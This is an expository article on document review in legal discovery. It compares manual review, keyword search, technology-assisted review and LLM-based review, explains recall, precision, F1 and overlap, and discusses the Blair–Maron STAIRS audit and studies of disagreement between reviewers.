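# Manual review and technology-assisted review of large document collections in legal discovery

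## What document review is and how its quality is measured

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit, before trial, in which each side can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the dispute. These documents used to be on paper, but now they are mostly email and attachments, along with text messages, spreadsheets and other files saved by a company's staff. A large case can involve millions of items. Document review is the work of deciding whether each item must go to the other side. Lawyers used to read everything, but since about 2005 software has done a growing part of the sorting, and researchers have been trying to find out whether the results are better or worse.

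### From the request to the signature

A review starts with a request for production, in which one party lists the kinds of documents it wants. The lawyers who write the request have not seen the other side's files, and the lawyers who have the files must search them on behalf of an opponent. Oard and Webber (2013), in their survey *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that this asymmetry is one reason US federal rules make the parties meet early and propose a plan to the court. The answering party must search for everything the request covers, and a court can punish it for leaving documents out or for burying them in a mass of others.

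A document is "responsive" if it falls within the request, even if it is unimportant. An email about a delivery date, for example, is responsive if the request covers deliveries. Researchers usually call such documents "relevant". The American test is broad by international standards. The test in England and Wales is narrower, covering roughly the documents a party relies on and those that help or hurt either side's case. A party to a German lawsuit can demand only documents it can identify individually.

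Before review begins, the responding party's lawyers choose whose files to collect and which dates and file types to include. Software then sets aside exact duplicates, which can shrink the collection considerably. In a collection of Enron emails that researchers have used to test search methods, the organisers classed 63% of the messages as copies of others. The lawyers' choices carry more risk, because no later review can find a document that nobody collected, and the usual measures of quality cover only the documents left after these steps.

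Responsive documents then go through a separate check for privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client and the lawyer's own preparation for the case. The check takes legal training, so it is expensive, and lawyers often do it by hand even where software did the first sorting. Oard and Webber quote a company representative who complained about firms that wanted $320 an hour for third-year associates to do it. The party withholds privileged documents and gives the other side a log of them. According to U.S. Courts, the latest amendments to Rule 26 took effect on December 1, 2025. The parties' discovery plan must now cover how and when they will describe what they withhold, as Bloomberg Government explains in *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*. A party can usually claw back a privileged document it hands over by accident, but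 the opposing lawyers may already have read it.

A document review ends with a lawyer's signature, which Rule 26(g)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires on every discovery response. The signature certifies a belief "formed after a reasonable inquiry", not that the response is complete. The rule applies the words "complete and correct" only to disclosures, the basic information that each side must volunteer without a request. The official advisory note, quoted in Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*, refers to "a reasonable effort" to make sure that the client has provided everything responsive. McConnell (2019), on the Drug and Device Law blog, calls plaintiffs' demands for a certificate of complete discovery "a departure from the Rules".

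A reasonable inquiry still takes some work. In *Venator v. Interstate Res., Inc.* (2016), a suit over an industrial accident, the court found that counsel had failed to supervise the search properly, involve the IT department or follow up afterwards. It remarked that a non-lawyer will typically need more guidance than a copy of the requests. Counsel had to pay the costs of the motion for sanctions, and the defendant had to pay $1,000.

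The duty also has an upper limit, which lawyers call proportionality. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) lists the six factors a court weighs: the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, the parties' relative access to the information, their resources, how much the documents would help to resolve the issues, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.) Neither rule sets the share of responsive documents a party has to find. A team that misses a fifth or two fifths of them may have done its duty, depending on the case and on what it would have cost to do better.

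Cost is therefore part of the legal test, and most of the cost is review. People in the field still quote a figure from RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), for which Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras collected spending data on 57 cases from eight very large companies. In the typical case, review took about 73% of the money spent on producing electronic documents, processing (thinning out and converting the files with software) took 19%, and collection took 8%. RAND warned that neither the companies nor the cases were a representative sample. None of the companies was yet using software that learns from lawyers' labels. Ahmadia and colleagues cite the same 73% fourteen years later and remark that little public information exists on what review costs. In one of the few cases they could point to, *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), the end-to-end bill for 322,524 documents was $791,700, or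 about $2.45 for each document collected. That is only one lawsuit, and it doesn't provide a newer estimate of review's share of the cost.

### Four ways to review a collection

In manual review, people read and label every document. Most are first-pass reviewers, who are junior or contract lawyers, or sometimes law students, working from a senior lawyer's instructions. A senior lawyer or subject-matter expert, whose reading of the request is authoritative, then re-reads a portion of the documents, commonly 5% to 15% according to Ahmadia and colleagues. Oard and Webber report averages of 20 to 25 documents an hour in research evaluations and cite a practitioner who put the industry average at 50 to 60. At 50 an hour, 100,000 documents take 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person. RAND saw little room to speed this up. The highest claimed rate it found was 100 documents an hour, or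 36 seconds each. In 36 seconds, a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words and take in half of them.

Keyword search filters a collection before anyone reads it. Lawyers draw up a list of terms, or a query that combines terms with "and", "or" and "not", and sometimes negotiate it with the other side. Software finds every document that matches, and first-pass reviewers read only those. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, write that lawyers seldom read a whole collection except in the smallest matters, so "manual review" usually means reading what the filters let through. Even then, non-responsive documents often outnumber responsive ones by ten to one. Grossman and Cormack's main complaint is that quality checks too often cover only the documents people read and leave out those the filter removed. They have an interest here, since they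 developed and advocate a competing method, but the complaint is hard to answer because even perfect reading of the filtered set cannot recover a responsive email that happened to use a different word.

Technology-assisted review (TAR) usually relies on software that learns from documents lawyers have labelled as responsive or not, though specialists occasionally write the sorting rules by hand. The learning software identifies which features of the text, mostly words and phrases, go with each label, then scores every document in the collection by how likely it is to be responsive. In the older workflow, lawyers train the software in rounds and test it against a control set, a random sample that they have labelled separately and kept out of the training. Once the scores are good enough, they freeze the ranking and choose a cutoff. In continuous active learning (CAL), the method Grossman and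 Cormack favour, people always read the highest-ranked documents next, and the software updates the ranking with every new label. Both workflows leave a large set of documents unreviewed because they rank too low, which practitioners call the null set. For the higher-ranked documents, a team can have a person confirm each one before it goes out (filtered TAR) or accept the software's label (unfiltered TAR).

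Generative AI review does not need training examples. A lawyer who knows the case writes instructions describing what is responsive, much like a protocol for first-pass reviewers, and a large language model applies them to each document. The model can also output a reason for each label and cite the passage it relied on. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a cycle in which the lawyer tries the instructions on a small set, studies where the model's labels differ from human labels, and revises the instructions. The team then tests the final instructions on a random sample that people have labelled without seeing the model's answers, before running the model on the whole collection. People read the test documents, the documents with uncertain labels, and a selection of the model's stated reasons. They may read nothing else, and the team again decides whether they check the documents that go to the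 other side. Ahmadia and colleagues caution that the stated reasons may not reflect how the model reached its label, and that a plausible reason can make a reviewer too trusting.

All four methods leave some documents that nobody looks at, if we count the filters that nearly always come before manual review. Depending on the method, a search term, a score, or a model given a page of instructions determines which documents those are.

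### Scoring a review

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are responsive. A review, by whatever method, labels 1,200 documents responsive, and 600 of those labels are correct.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Review labels responsive | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Review labels not responsive | 400 | 98,400 | 98,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

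The columns depend on a reference standard, the set of labels that the scorer treats as correct. For now, we assume that someone knows the true label of each document.

Richness is the share of the collection that is responsive, here 1,000 documents out of 100,000, or 1%. It doesn't measure the quality of the review, but it greatly affects how hard everything else is to measure.

Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 responsive ones, and a review labels 1,200 documents responsive, 600 of them correctly. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Precision is the share of the documents labelled responsive that really are, here 600 of 1,200, or 50%. Recall is the measure closest to the legal duty to search, while poor precision mainly costs money and adds unresponsive documents to what the other side receives. Either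 measure is easy to maximise alone. Handing over the entire collection would give 100% recall but 1% precision, and handing over a single responsive document would give 100% precision but 0.1% recall.

F1 combines the two in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.6) = 54.5%

An ordinary average of recall and precision can hide very low precision. The party that handed all 100,000 documents to its opponent would average 50.5%, which looks respectable, but its F1 would be only 2%. F1 treats recall and precision as equally important, though a requesting party that fears missing a decisive email has reason to give recall more weight. A weighted version of F1 lets people favour one over the other.

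Overlap is useful for comparing two reviewers when neither counts as the standard. Let the columns of the table stand for a second reviewer's labels instead of the truth. Both reviewers chose 600 documents, and at least one of them chose 1,600 (600 + 600 + 400), so the overlap is 600 / 1,600, or 37.5%. Statisticians know this as the Jaccard index. It always looks harsher than F1, except when both are 0 or 100%, though the two carry the same information:

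F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap)

An overlap of 37.5% and an F1 of 54.5% represent the same level of agreement. Some studies report overlap and others report F1, sometimes under the name "positive agreement", so readers comparing two results need to check which measure each study used.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is the most familiar measure and the least helpful. Here it is (600 + 98,400) / 100,000, or 99%, even though the review missed 400 of the 1,000 responsive documents and half of the documents it selected were not responsive. A lawyer who labelled the whole collection "not responsive" without opening any documents would also score 99%. When responsive documents are rare, accuracy mostly measures how many irrelevant documents the collection contains.

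### Counting the documents nobody found

In a real case, nobody knows every number in the table. The team knows that it labelled 1,200 documents responsive, and it can estimate precision by carefully checking those 1,200 again. Calculating recall also requires the number of responsive documents the review missed. Those 400 are somewhere among the 98,800 documents it set aside, and to count them exactly, someone would have to read all 98,800, which the team was trying to avoid.

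The standard way to estimate how many responsive documents a review missed is to read a random sample of the discarded documents and scale up. Sampling adds uncertainty, but statisticians can put bounds on it. The harder problem is that the person reading the sample is also a reviewer, and reviewers are inconsistent. Grossman and Cormack state that no two reviewers will pick exactly the same set of responsive documents, however skilled they are and however precise their instructions. The same reviewer will not pick exactly the same set twice either.

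When responsive documents are scarce, a second reader's small errors can badly distort the estimate of recall, because even a tiny rate of false alarms applies to an enormous number of documents. Suppose a second reader checks all 98,800 discarded documents, recognises 80% of the 400 responsive ones and wrongly marks 1% of the others as responsive. The reader will report 320 real misses and 984 false ones, so the review's recall will be estimated at 600 / 1,904, or about 32%, when it is actually 60%. A stricter reader who never wrongly marks a document as responsive but recognises only half of the responsive ones will report 200 misses, which puts estimated recall at 75%. Oard and Webber make the general point that one cannot count on such errors to cancel out.

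Letting the subject-matter expert settle the labels helps, but experts are too busy and too expensive to label more than a small part of a collection, and Oard and Webber note that experts also make mistakes. Grossman and Cormack argue that, for most practical purposes, the set of documents that any informed, diligent reviewer picks in good faith is close enough to the ideal. If courts accept such a set from people, they argue, courts should also accept one from a TAR method that is at least as accurate. This seems right as an argument for equal treatment, but it makes human performance the standard and doesn't help estimate how many responsive documents both methods miss.

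Disagreement between reviewers also limits how well any review can appear to do. Oard and Webber explain that the F1 between two human reviewers is an approximate upper bound on a system's measured F1 against either of them. If the rows and columns of the table recorded the decisions of two competent lawyers, software that copied the first lawyer's every decision would have an F1 of 54.5% against the second.

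## An audit of searches that lawyers believed were complete

Counting the documents that a search missed is expensive, and few researchers have tried it on a real lawsuit. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) describes one attempt, which took two researchers and six support staff six months and cost almost half a million dollars. The lawyers believed that their keyword searches were finding more than 75% of the documents they needed, but Blair and Maron estimated that the searches found 20%.

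Blair (1996) later explained in *STAIRS Redux* that the case was a $237 million dispute between the City of San Francisco and the contractors building the Bay Area Rapid Transit system. A defendant paid for the study, which took place just after the case settled. The company had other lawsuits pending and wanted the study to show that its search system worked well. So did IBM, which sold the system and said its own tests showed recall of 80% to 90%. If the sponsor's interests had swayed the researchers, they would have reported higher recall.

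The defence had loaded just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages on paper, into STAIRS, IBM's keyword search system. For most documents, editors had entered only the passages they thought most significant. The searchable text came to a little over 100,000 pages, according to *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986). A search could therefore also miss a document because the search term appeared only in a passage the editors had left out.

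### How the searches ran

The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information they would want at trial. The requests covered their own side's files, so "responsive" here means that the lawyer who wrote the request judged the document useful. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the responsive documents for each request, and all of the "vital" ones.

One of two paralegals, both experienced with STAIRS and familiar with the case, turned each request into queries and sent the lawyer photocopies of the results. The lawyer rated each document vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and the first three ratings counted as responsive. The lawyer could ask for more searching any number of times. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that he or she believed they included more than 75% of the relevant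 documents. Every search took more than one query, and many went through ten or more revisions.

### Estimating what the searches missed

Blair and Maron looked for missed documents by sampling the whole collection at random, but found none. A typical request had only 100 to 200 responsive documents, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection. A random sample of 400 would therefore contain one or two, and the lawyers might already have seen those.

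The researchers therefore sampled the places where missed documents were most likely to be. If a successful query had asked for documents containing A and B and C and D, they ran variations such as A and B and C but not D, or A and B but neither C nor D. Four terms give 14 such variations, leaving out the original query and the search for documents that contain none of the terms. The results of these variations don't overlap with each other or with those of the original query. The researchers also added synonyms to widen the searches.

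They then drew random samples from these sets and sent them to the lawyers, who did not know that the documents came from outside their own searches. Suppose a search had found 30 responsive documents, the neighbouring sets held 1,000 documents, and the lawyer marked 24 of a sample of 200 (12%) as responsive. The sets would then contain about 120 missed documents, and estimated recall would be 30 / (30 + 120), or 20%.

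This estimate is subject to sampling error, but the larger problem is that it omits responsive documents outside the chosen sets. If another 50 existed elsewhere in the collection, recall in the example would be 30 / 200, or 15%. Sampling error aside, the method therefore gives a maximum for recall, and Blair and Maron thought they might have found less than half of the missed documents. An evaluator who searches less thoroughly also finds fewer missed documents and so reports higher recall. "A sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations," Blair wrote in 1996. Modern teams more often sample the whole unreviewed set, which avoids this bias but brings back the problem that responsive documents are scarce there.

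Inconsistent judgments by the lawyers could also have made the estimate wrong, so the researchers sent them some of the same batches again, weeks or months apart. A few ratings dropped, for instance from "vital" to the next category down, but no document changed between responsive and not responsive. That is unusually consistent, though it doesn't show whether the two lawyers would have agreed with each other, since each judged only his or her own requests.

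### What they found

Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias in the ratings. The averages below, with 95% confidence margins for recall, come from Blair's 1986 article.

| Documents counted as responsive | Recall the lawyers required | Estimated recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vital, satisfactory or marginally relevant | 75% | 20.0% (±4.9) | 79.0% |
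| Vital or satisfactory | none stated | 25.3% (±6.6) | 56.6% |
| Vital only | 100% | 48.2% (±14.8) | 18.2% |

Only one of the 40 searches reached the lawyers' 75% mark, with recall of 78.7%. The next best had recall of 50%, and half of the searches were below 15%.

The searches did better on vital documents, finding an average of 48.2% of them, though people who quote the 20% figure tend to leave this out. Even so, the lawyers had asked for every vital document. This average excludes 13 requests for which nobody found a vital document. If each of those requests had one that everybody missed, the average would fall to 32.6%.

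Blair and Maron had a lawyer repeat five of the searches at the terminal, without a paralegal in between. Average recall rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, still far below 75%. With only five requests, the difference could easily be chance.

### Words that no searcher foresaw

One request concerned an accident that had become part of the litigation. The paralegals searched for "accident" together with several proper names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those involved, who were perhaps at fault, preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", which made damaging evidence harder to find. One document mentioned only "the subject of your last letter", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. Other responsive documents discussed the technical causes without mentioning the accident, or were written before it happened.

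Another request concerned "trap correction". The researchers found missed documents that referred to it as the "wire warp", and others that used the name "shunt correction system". They learned that the inventor was Coxwell, and that in his own papers he called it the "Roman circle method". Tests in another city were called "air truck". The researchers stopped after more than 40 hours of searching on this topic because they had run out of time.

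The searches often missed useful terms. For one request, the searchers had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that brought in further responsive documents. For another, the researchers added 44 terms to the original four. Some documents about "steel quantity" gave only the number of girders and beams, without using that phrase, and in others "gauge" was misspelled as "guage".

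A searcher who tried to avoid the problem with broad terms soon had too much to read. One keyword matched more than 10,000 documents, a quarter of the collection. The usual remedy was to add another term with "and", which shortens the list but also drops every responsive document that lacks the new word. Blair and Maron illustrate this loss with invented probabilities. If a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a word, and a responsive document has a 70% chance of containing it, the search succeeds 42% of the time. Requiring a second word, with chances of 50% and 60%, cuts that to 12.6%. If the search requires five words and every chance is 70%, it succeeds 2.8% of the time.

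This arithmetic overstates how much a search would miss, because it treats the chances as independent and describes a single query, whereas the real searches pooled the results of many. But it explains why searches could return mostly relevant documents and still miss most of the relevant ones in the collection.

### Salton's objection

Gerard Salton, a computer scientist at Cornell whose earlier experiments had favoured automatic search, thought Blair and Maron had drawn the wrong conclusion. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he argued that their result was typical of narrow searches, and even good. His main evidence was an evaluation of Medlars, a medical literature service with more than 700,000 documents that human indexers had labelled by subject. Narrow Medlars searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as STAIRS. Broad ones reached 89% recall,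 but precision fell to 20% and users had to look through 500 to 600 documents. On this view, the lawyers could have achieved much higher recall by broadening their queries and accepting more irrelevant documents. Salton also recommended giving more weight to distinctive words and ranking the results, an approach that TAR later developed much further.

In the San Francisco case, with 100 to 200 responsive documents per request, 89% recall at 20% precision would have meant reading roughly 450 to 900 documents per request. That seems manageable for one important question, but all 51 requests would have required between 23,000 and 45,000 readings, in a collection of 40,000 documents.

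The trade may not have been even that good. Salton himself thought Medlars users avoided getting too many results because the collection covered all of biomedicine, which made unrelated material easy to exclude, whereas every document in the STAIRS collection concerned the same lawsuit. Blair had also cited work by the information scientist Don Swanson arguing that the Medlars evaluation estimated recall with a biased method, so the 89% may be too high.

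Blair and Maron (1990), in *Full-text information retrieval*, answered Salton point by point. Blair's 1996 article leaves that exchange aside but reports further tests that bear on it. STAIRS could already rank results by five formulas based on word counts, and none of the rankings correlated significantly with the lawyers' ratings. It also had a thesaurus that had taken an engineer 18 months and about $150,000 to build. The thesaurus found no responsive documents that ordinary searching had missed, because it linked engineering terms and the lawyers needed the various ways people talked about legal issues. Blair added that conditions had been unusually favourable. The two lawyers and two paralegals had personally picked the documents for the collection over a year, and IBM brought prospective customers to watch them search. He concluded that 20% recall was a best case for STAIRS.

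The ranking tests only partly address Salton's objection. STAIRS ranked only documents that a query had already returned, in sets of 200 or fewer, so ranking could not recover a document that the query had excluded. Salton wanted the software to weight words based on the whole collection before the search, which Blair and Maron did not try.

Salton was also right that Blair and Maron had no basis for preferring manual indexing, since they never measured it. In a NASA test he cited, on 44,000 documents, plain-language searches of titles and abstracts had 78% recall, against 56% for manual indexing. Abstracts are tidier than office correspondence, but the result makes it hard to argue that text search must fail on a collection of this size. The 20% recall is best read as a result for one team using one kind of search on one difficult collection.

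Salton's objection does not address the lawyers' mistaken belief that they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had set that figure as a minimum, could have the searches revised as often as they wanted, and stopped because they thought they had reached it, not because they had knowingly accepted low recall to reduce their reading. They could have tried broader queries at any time, but a lawyer who believes a search has already found 75% has little reason to do so.

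### Why the lawyers suspected nothing

The lawyers saw only what the searches returned, and about four in five of those documents were responsive. Finding plenty makes it seem that little is left, which Swanson had called the "fallacy of abundance." But Blair found that the lawyers sometimes asked for more searching after a batch in which every document was responsive, and accepted other searches even as precision fell, so they were not simply mistaking precision for recall.

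The lawyers overestimated how complete their searches were even though they had chosen the documents themselves. They remembered the gist of what they had read, but not how many such documents there were or the exact words in them. Sometimes a lawyer said there ought to be more documents and the team kept searching, but the lawyer was still satisfied too early.

The 20% figure comes from repeated searches, though readers often take it as a measure of manual review. Nobody in the experiment read all 40,000 documents to answer a request. *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (2018) calls the method interactive search and judging, in which people run repeated searches and judge the results, and adds that researchers have rarely evaluated how well it achieves high recall. The San Francisco lawyers never saw most of the documents they missed, whereas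 a first-pass reviewer who wrongly rejects a document has at least had it on the screen. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many responsive documents people miss when they read everything. It does give a reason not to accept a reviewer's sense of completeness as evidence of recall, since a reviewer who rejects a responsive document also gets no signal of the mistake.

People generally stop searching when what they have feels "good enough", as Maxwell (2020) put it in a talk that cited Dostert and Kelly's *Users' stopping behaviors and estimates of recall* (2009) among the studies that found this. This can be sensible. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes that software stop once the evidence is sufficient for the decision at hand, because a conclusion may be clear long before anyone has found every document. Stopping early may therefore suit a lawyer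 preparing a defence, but not one answering an opponent's request, because the opponent needs the documents and cannot see what the search missed. In the San Francisco case, the defendant had persuaded the city that the defence had better command of the documents, which Blair counts among the reasons the city agreed to settle.

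## Second reviews of the same documents: how far reviewers agree

The two lawyers in the San Francisco case were consistent with themselves, but nobody tested whether they agreed with each other. Later researchers gave the same documents to different people and found far less consistency. Two reviewers usually disagree about more than half of the documents that at least one of them labels responsive. This makes it hard to tell whether software does better than people, because people supply the labels that count as correct.

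### Three assessors for each topic

The usual starting point is a study of news articles rather than lawsuits. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) drew on the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search experiments that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. For each of 49 topics, the professional assessor who had written the topic labelled the documents first. A second and a third assessor then each labelled up to 200 of the documents that the first had judged relevant and up to 200 that the first had judged irrelevant. The average overlap was 42.1% between the first and second assessors, 49.4% between the first and third, and 42.6% between the second and third.

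Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, note that these overlaps are among the highest reported. They add that lawyers tend to think the result doesn't apply to them, because they believe that a production request is more precise than an ordinary search topic and that lawyers judge documents better than other people do.

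### The Verizon documents

Researchers were able to check how far reviewers agree using a real case. When Verizon acquired the telephone company MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents for its antitrust review. A team of 225 lawyers read 1.6 million documents in about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. Their work cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document, and Verizon handed over 176,440 items.

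About two years later, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, drew a random sample of 5,000 of these documents and had two teams label them again. Each team had five reviewers experienced in the subject, and neither knew the original labels. The original lawyers had labelled 488 of the 5,000 documents responsive (9.8%). Team A labelled 1,209 responsive (24%) and Team B 1,438 (29%). Grossman and Cormack calculated from the published counts that the overlap with the original production was 16.3% for Team A and 15.8% for Team B. The two new teams' overlap with each other was 28.1%.

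Team A agreed with the original lawyers on 76% of all 5,000 documents and Team B on 72%, but rejecting every document unread would have produced 90% agreement.

These overlaps are well below Voorhees's, but much of the gap could come from the mix of documents rather than from lawyers agreeing less than TREC's assessors do. In 2008, the organisers of TREC's Legal Track, which tests search methods on mock production requests, had new reviewers relabel small sets of documents from earlier years. The first reviewers had marked half of each set responsive. Roitblat and colleagues report that the new reviewers accepted 58% of those documents and 18% of the rest. In a half-and-half set, these rates give an overlap of 49%, about what Voorhees found. If the first reviewers had marked only 10% of the documents responsive, as in the Verizon sample, the same rates would give 22%, because the second reviewers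 would have many more rejected documents to accept.

Voorhees's figures have this problem. In *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012) point out that her second and third assessors relabelled about 91% of the documents the topic's author had accepted but only 14% of those the author had rejected. When they projected the results onto all the documents the author had labelled, the overlaps with the author fell from 42.1% and 49.4% to 29.5% and 35.0%. Assessors of news articles and reviewers of Verizon's files may therefore be about equally inconsistent.

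### From overlap to F1

The formula that converts overlap into F1 follows from the definitions of the two measures. Suppose two reviewers both label *a* documents responsive, the first alone labels another *b*, and the second alone labels another *c*. If the first reviewer's labels count as the reference standard, the second reviewer has:

recall = a / (a + b)

precision = a / (a + c)

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

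The overlap, J, is a / (a + b + c). Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 fraction by a + b + c turns the top into 2J and the bottom into 1 + J:

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

Using the second reviewer as the standard instead swaps recall and precision but leaves F1 unchanged. Teams A and B, with an overlap of 28%, therefore each score an F1 of about 44% against the other. The two teams could be equally good, and both could be much better than this score suggests.

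### Two reference standards for the same labels

Teams A and B disagreed on 1,487 documents. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the study's authors, settled these without knowing how the original lawyers had labelled them. His decisions and the labels the teams had agreed on form a second reference standard, with 955 responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack compared the teams' scores under both standards. The table also shows the two software systems that Roitblat and colleagues tested.

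| | Recall, original production as standard | Precision | F1 | Recall, Oot's adjudication as standard | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Team A | 48.8% | 19.7% | 28.0% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| Team B | 53.9% | 18.3% | 27.3% | 83.6% | 55.5% | 66.7% |
| System C | 45.8% | 27.1% | 34.1% | – | – | – |
| System D | 52.7% | 29.5% | 37.8% | – | – | – |

Both teams' F1 scores more than double, although neither team changed a single label.

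The scores are higher partly because of how the adjudicated standard was made. Oot reviewed only the documents on which the teams disagreed. For the other 3,513, the standard uses the label both teams gave, so neither team can be marked wrong, even if both missed a responsive document.

The original production is not a strong standard either. Roitblat and colleagues say that few if any of the 225 lawyers knew much about the business issues when they started, and that long hours almost certainly made them tired and inattentive. Measured against the adjudicated labels, the original review found only 216 of the 955 responsive documents (23% recall), with 44% precision. The original lawyers had rejected 428 of the 580 documents that both new teams independently judged responsive.

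The original lawyers may have missed most of what the Justice Department wanted, or the new teams, with no client to protect and no deadline, may have read the request more broadly than Verizon's lawyers had. The department accepted the production, but it could not see what Verizon had left out.

### Why the software result is inconclusive

Two companies volunteered to classify all 1.8 million usable documents, also without knowing the original labels. Their systems had F1s of 34% and 38% when scored against the original production, 6 to 11 points above the human teams. Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the software was at least as accurate as a second human review on every measure they used.

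One company had based its classifications partly on the adjudicated labels, so nobody can fairly score the software against them. That leaves only the original production as the standard for comparison. Although Grossman and Cormack favour technology-assisted review, they call the result inconclusive because the software's lead is small compared with the 40-point change from switching standards.

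The software was also more selective. It labelled 16% to 17% of the documents responsive, closer to the original lawyers' 9.5% than the human teams were, which helps precision when the standard is narrow. But selectivity doesn't explain all of the software's lead in reproducing the original lawyers' choices. Roitblat and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures how well a reviewer distinguishes responsive from non-responsive documents, separately from how readily the reviewer labels documents responsive. Their counts give a d′ of about 0.75 for each human team and about 1.0 and 1.2 for the two systems.

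One reason could be that software applies the same rule to every document. Roitblat and colleagues note that two inconsistent reviewers will agree with each other less than an inconsistent reviewer will agree with a consistent system. Less random variation is an advantage, but a system can also be consistently wrong, and comparing its results with the original production can't rule that out. The study gives a reason to doubt that a second manual review would have been better than software, but it doesn't show how many responsive documents either method found.

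### What the 65% ceiling limits

Voorhees called 65% recall at 65% precision a "practical upper bound" for search systems, because people agree at about that level. Like any bound based on human disagreement, it limits a system's measured score, not how many responsive documents the system can find. It also applies only if the system has no more information about how the person who first judged the documents interpreted the topic than another competent reader would have.

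A system can exceed the bound if its team learns how the person who sets the standard judges relevance. In TREC's 2008 Legal Track, teams could spend up to ten hours with that person, a subject-matter expert called the topic authority. H5, a legal search company, achieved 62.4% recall and 81.0% precision on a collection of 6.9 million tobacco documents, an F1 of 70.5%. Its measured recall was much lower before the topic authority overturned some of the first-pass reviewers' labels on appeal, so the final score partly reflects corrections to the standard.

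The 65% figure also depends on Voorhees's sample. If Webber, Chandar and Carterette's corrected overlaps are right, the formula gives F1s of only about 46% and 52% between the topic's author and the other assessors, though it is only approximate for averages over many topics. A production with 65% recall and 65% precision by one expert's labels would then agree with that expert considerably better than a second person normally does.

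The ceiling matters less when researchers only want to know which of two systems is better. Voorhees ranked the competing TREC systems by each assessor's labels and found nearly the same order each time, with an average correlation of 0.94. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites similar findings going back to 1968. According to a NIST presentation, a system's absolute score changes with the assessor, but comparisons between systems almost always give the same result.

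Lawyers, however, need the absolute score to decide whether a particular search was good enough. Comparisons are also less stable when people do much of the work. Webber, Chandar and Carterette note that correcting reviewers' errors in the 2008 Legal Track changed the teams' relative scores considerably.

### Error or difference of opinion

Barnett and Godjevac (2011), two e-discovery consultants, compared seven groups of reviewers on one set of documents. Any two groups gave the same label to 66% to 85% of the documents, and no group's work was clearly the best. Some in the field conclude from results like these that responsiveness is a matter of opinion and that no set of labels can be the correct one. Grossman and Cormack (2012) argue in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* that most of the inconsistency is human error.

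In one game, eleven e-discovery specialists, including lawyers and judges, looked at 25 letter Ts and picked out those that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. The height and width of each T differed by more than 5%, so every T had a right answer. The players produced nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Two players chose no Ts at all, so they agreed with each other perfectly, but both were right only 64% of the time. People can therefore disagree about a question that has an objective answer, and their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. But the game can't show that responsiveness also has an objective answer, because people can only judge whether a document is responsive by interpreting the request.

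Grossman and Cormack's main evidence comes from the 2009 Legal Track, which used seven mock requests. Law students and contract lawyers labelled about 49,000 documents, following guidelines from the expert for each request. The competing teams could then appeal any label to that expert. They appealed 2,976 labels, and the experts reversed 2,652 (89%).

For each request, either Grossman or Cormack re-read up to 50 documents that the expert had changed to responsive and up to 50 that the expert had changed to not responsive. They asked whether a reasonable person could have defended either label. They found the expert clearly right almost 90% of the time and clearly wrong about 5% of the time, with only about 5% of the documents arguable. They had expected most of the disagreements to be borderline.

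Webber, Chandar and Carterette object that the sample was biased because teams appealed only the labels they considered plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack had argued that every step of the selection favoured controversial documents, which should have produced more arguable cases. The early steps did favour such documents, since TREC's sampling emphasised those on which the teams disagreed. But a team has little reason to appeal a label that could go either way, and the study excluded every appeal the expert rejected. Successful appeals would be mostly clear errors even if most disagreements were arguable, so the 5% figure is weak evidence about reviewers' disagreements in general.

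A smaller check in the same article raises another doubt. Cormack re-read 100 documents on which Grossman, the expert for a request about document destruction, had reversed the first-pass reviewer. He thought nine were arguable and that she was wrong on one. Grossman then judged those ten again without seeing any of the earlier labels. She found eight of the nine arguable documents clear, but on three of those eight she gave the opposite answer to her original one. These results don't provide an error rate, because the ten documents were the most doubtful of the 100 and she had not had the option of calling a document arguable in 2009. But they show that an expert can find a document clear and still disagree with her own earlier decision, which makes "clearly responsive" a less solid category than it must be for the argument to hold.

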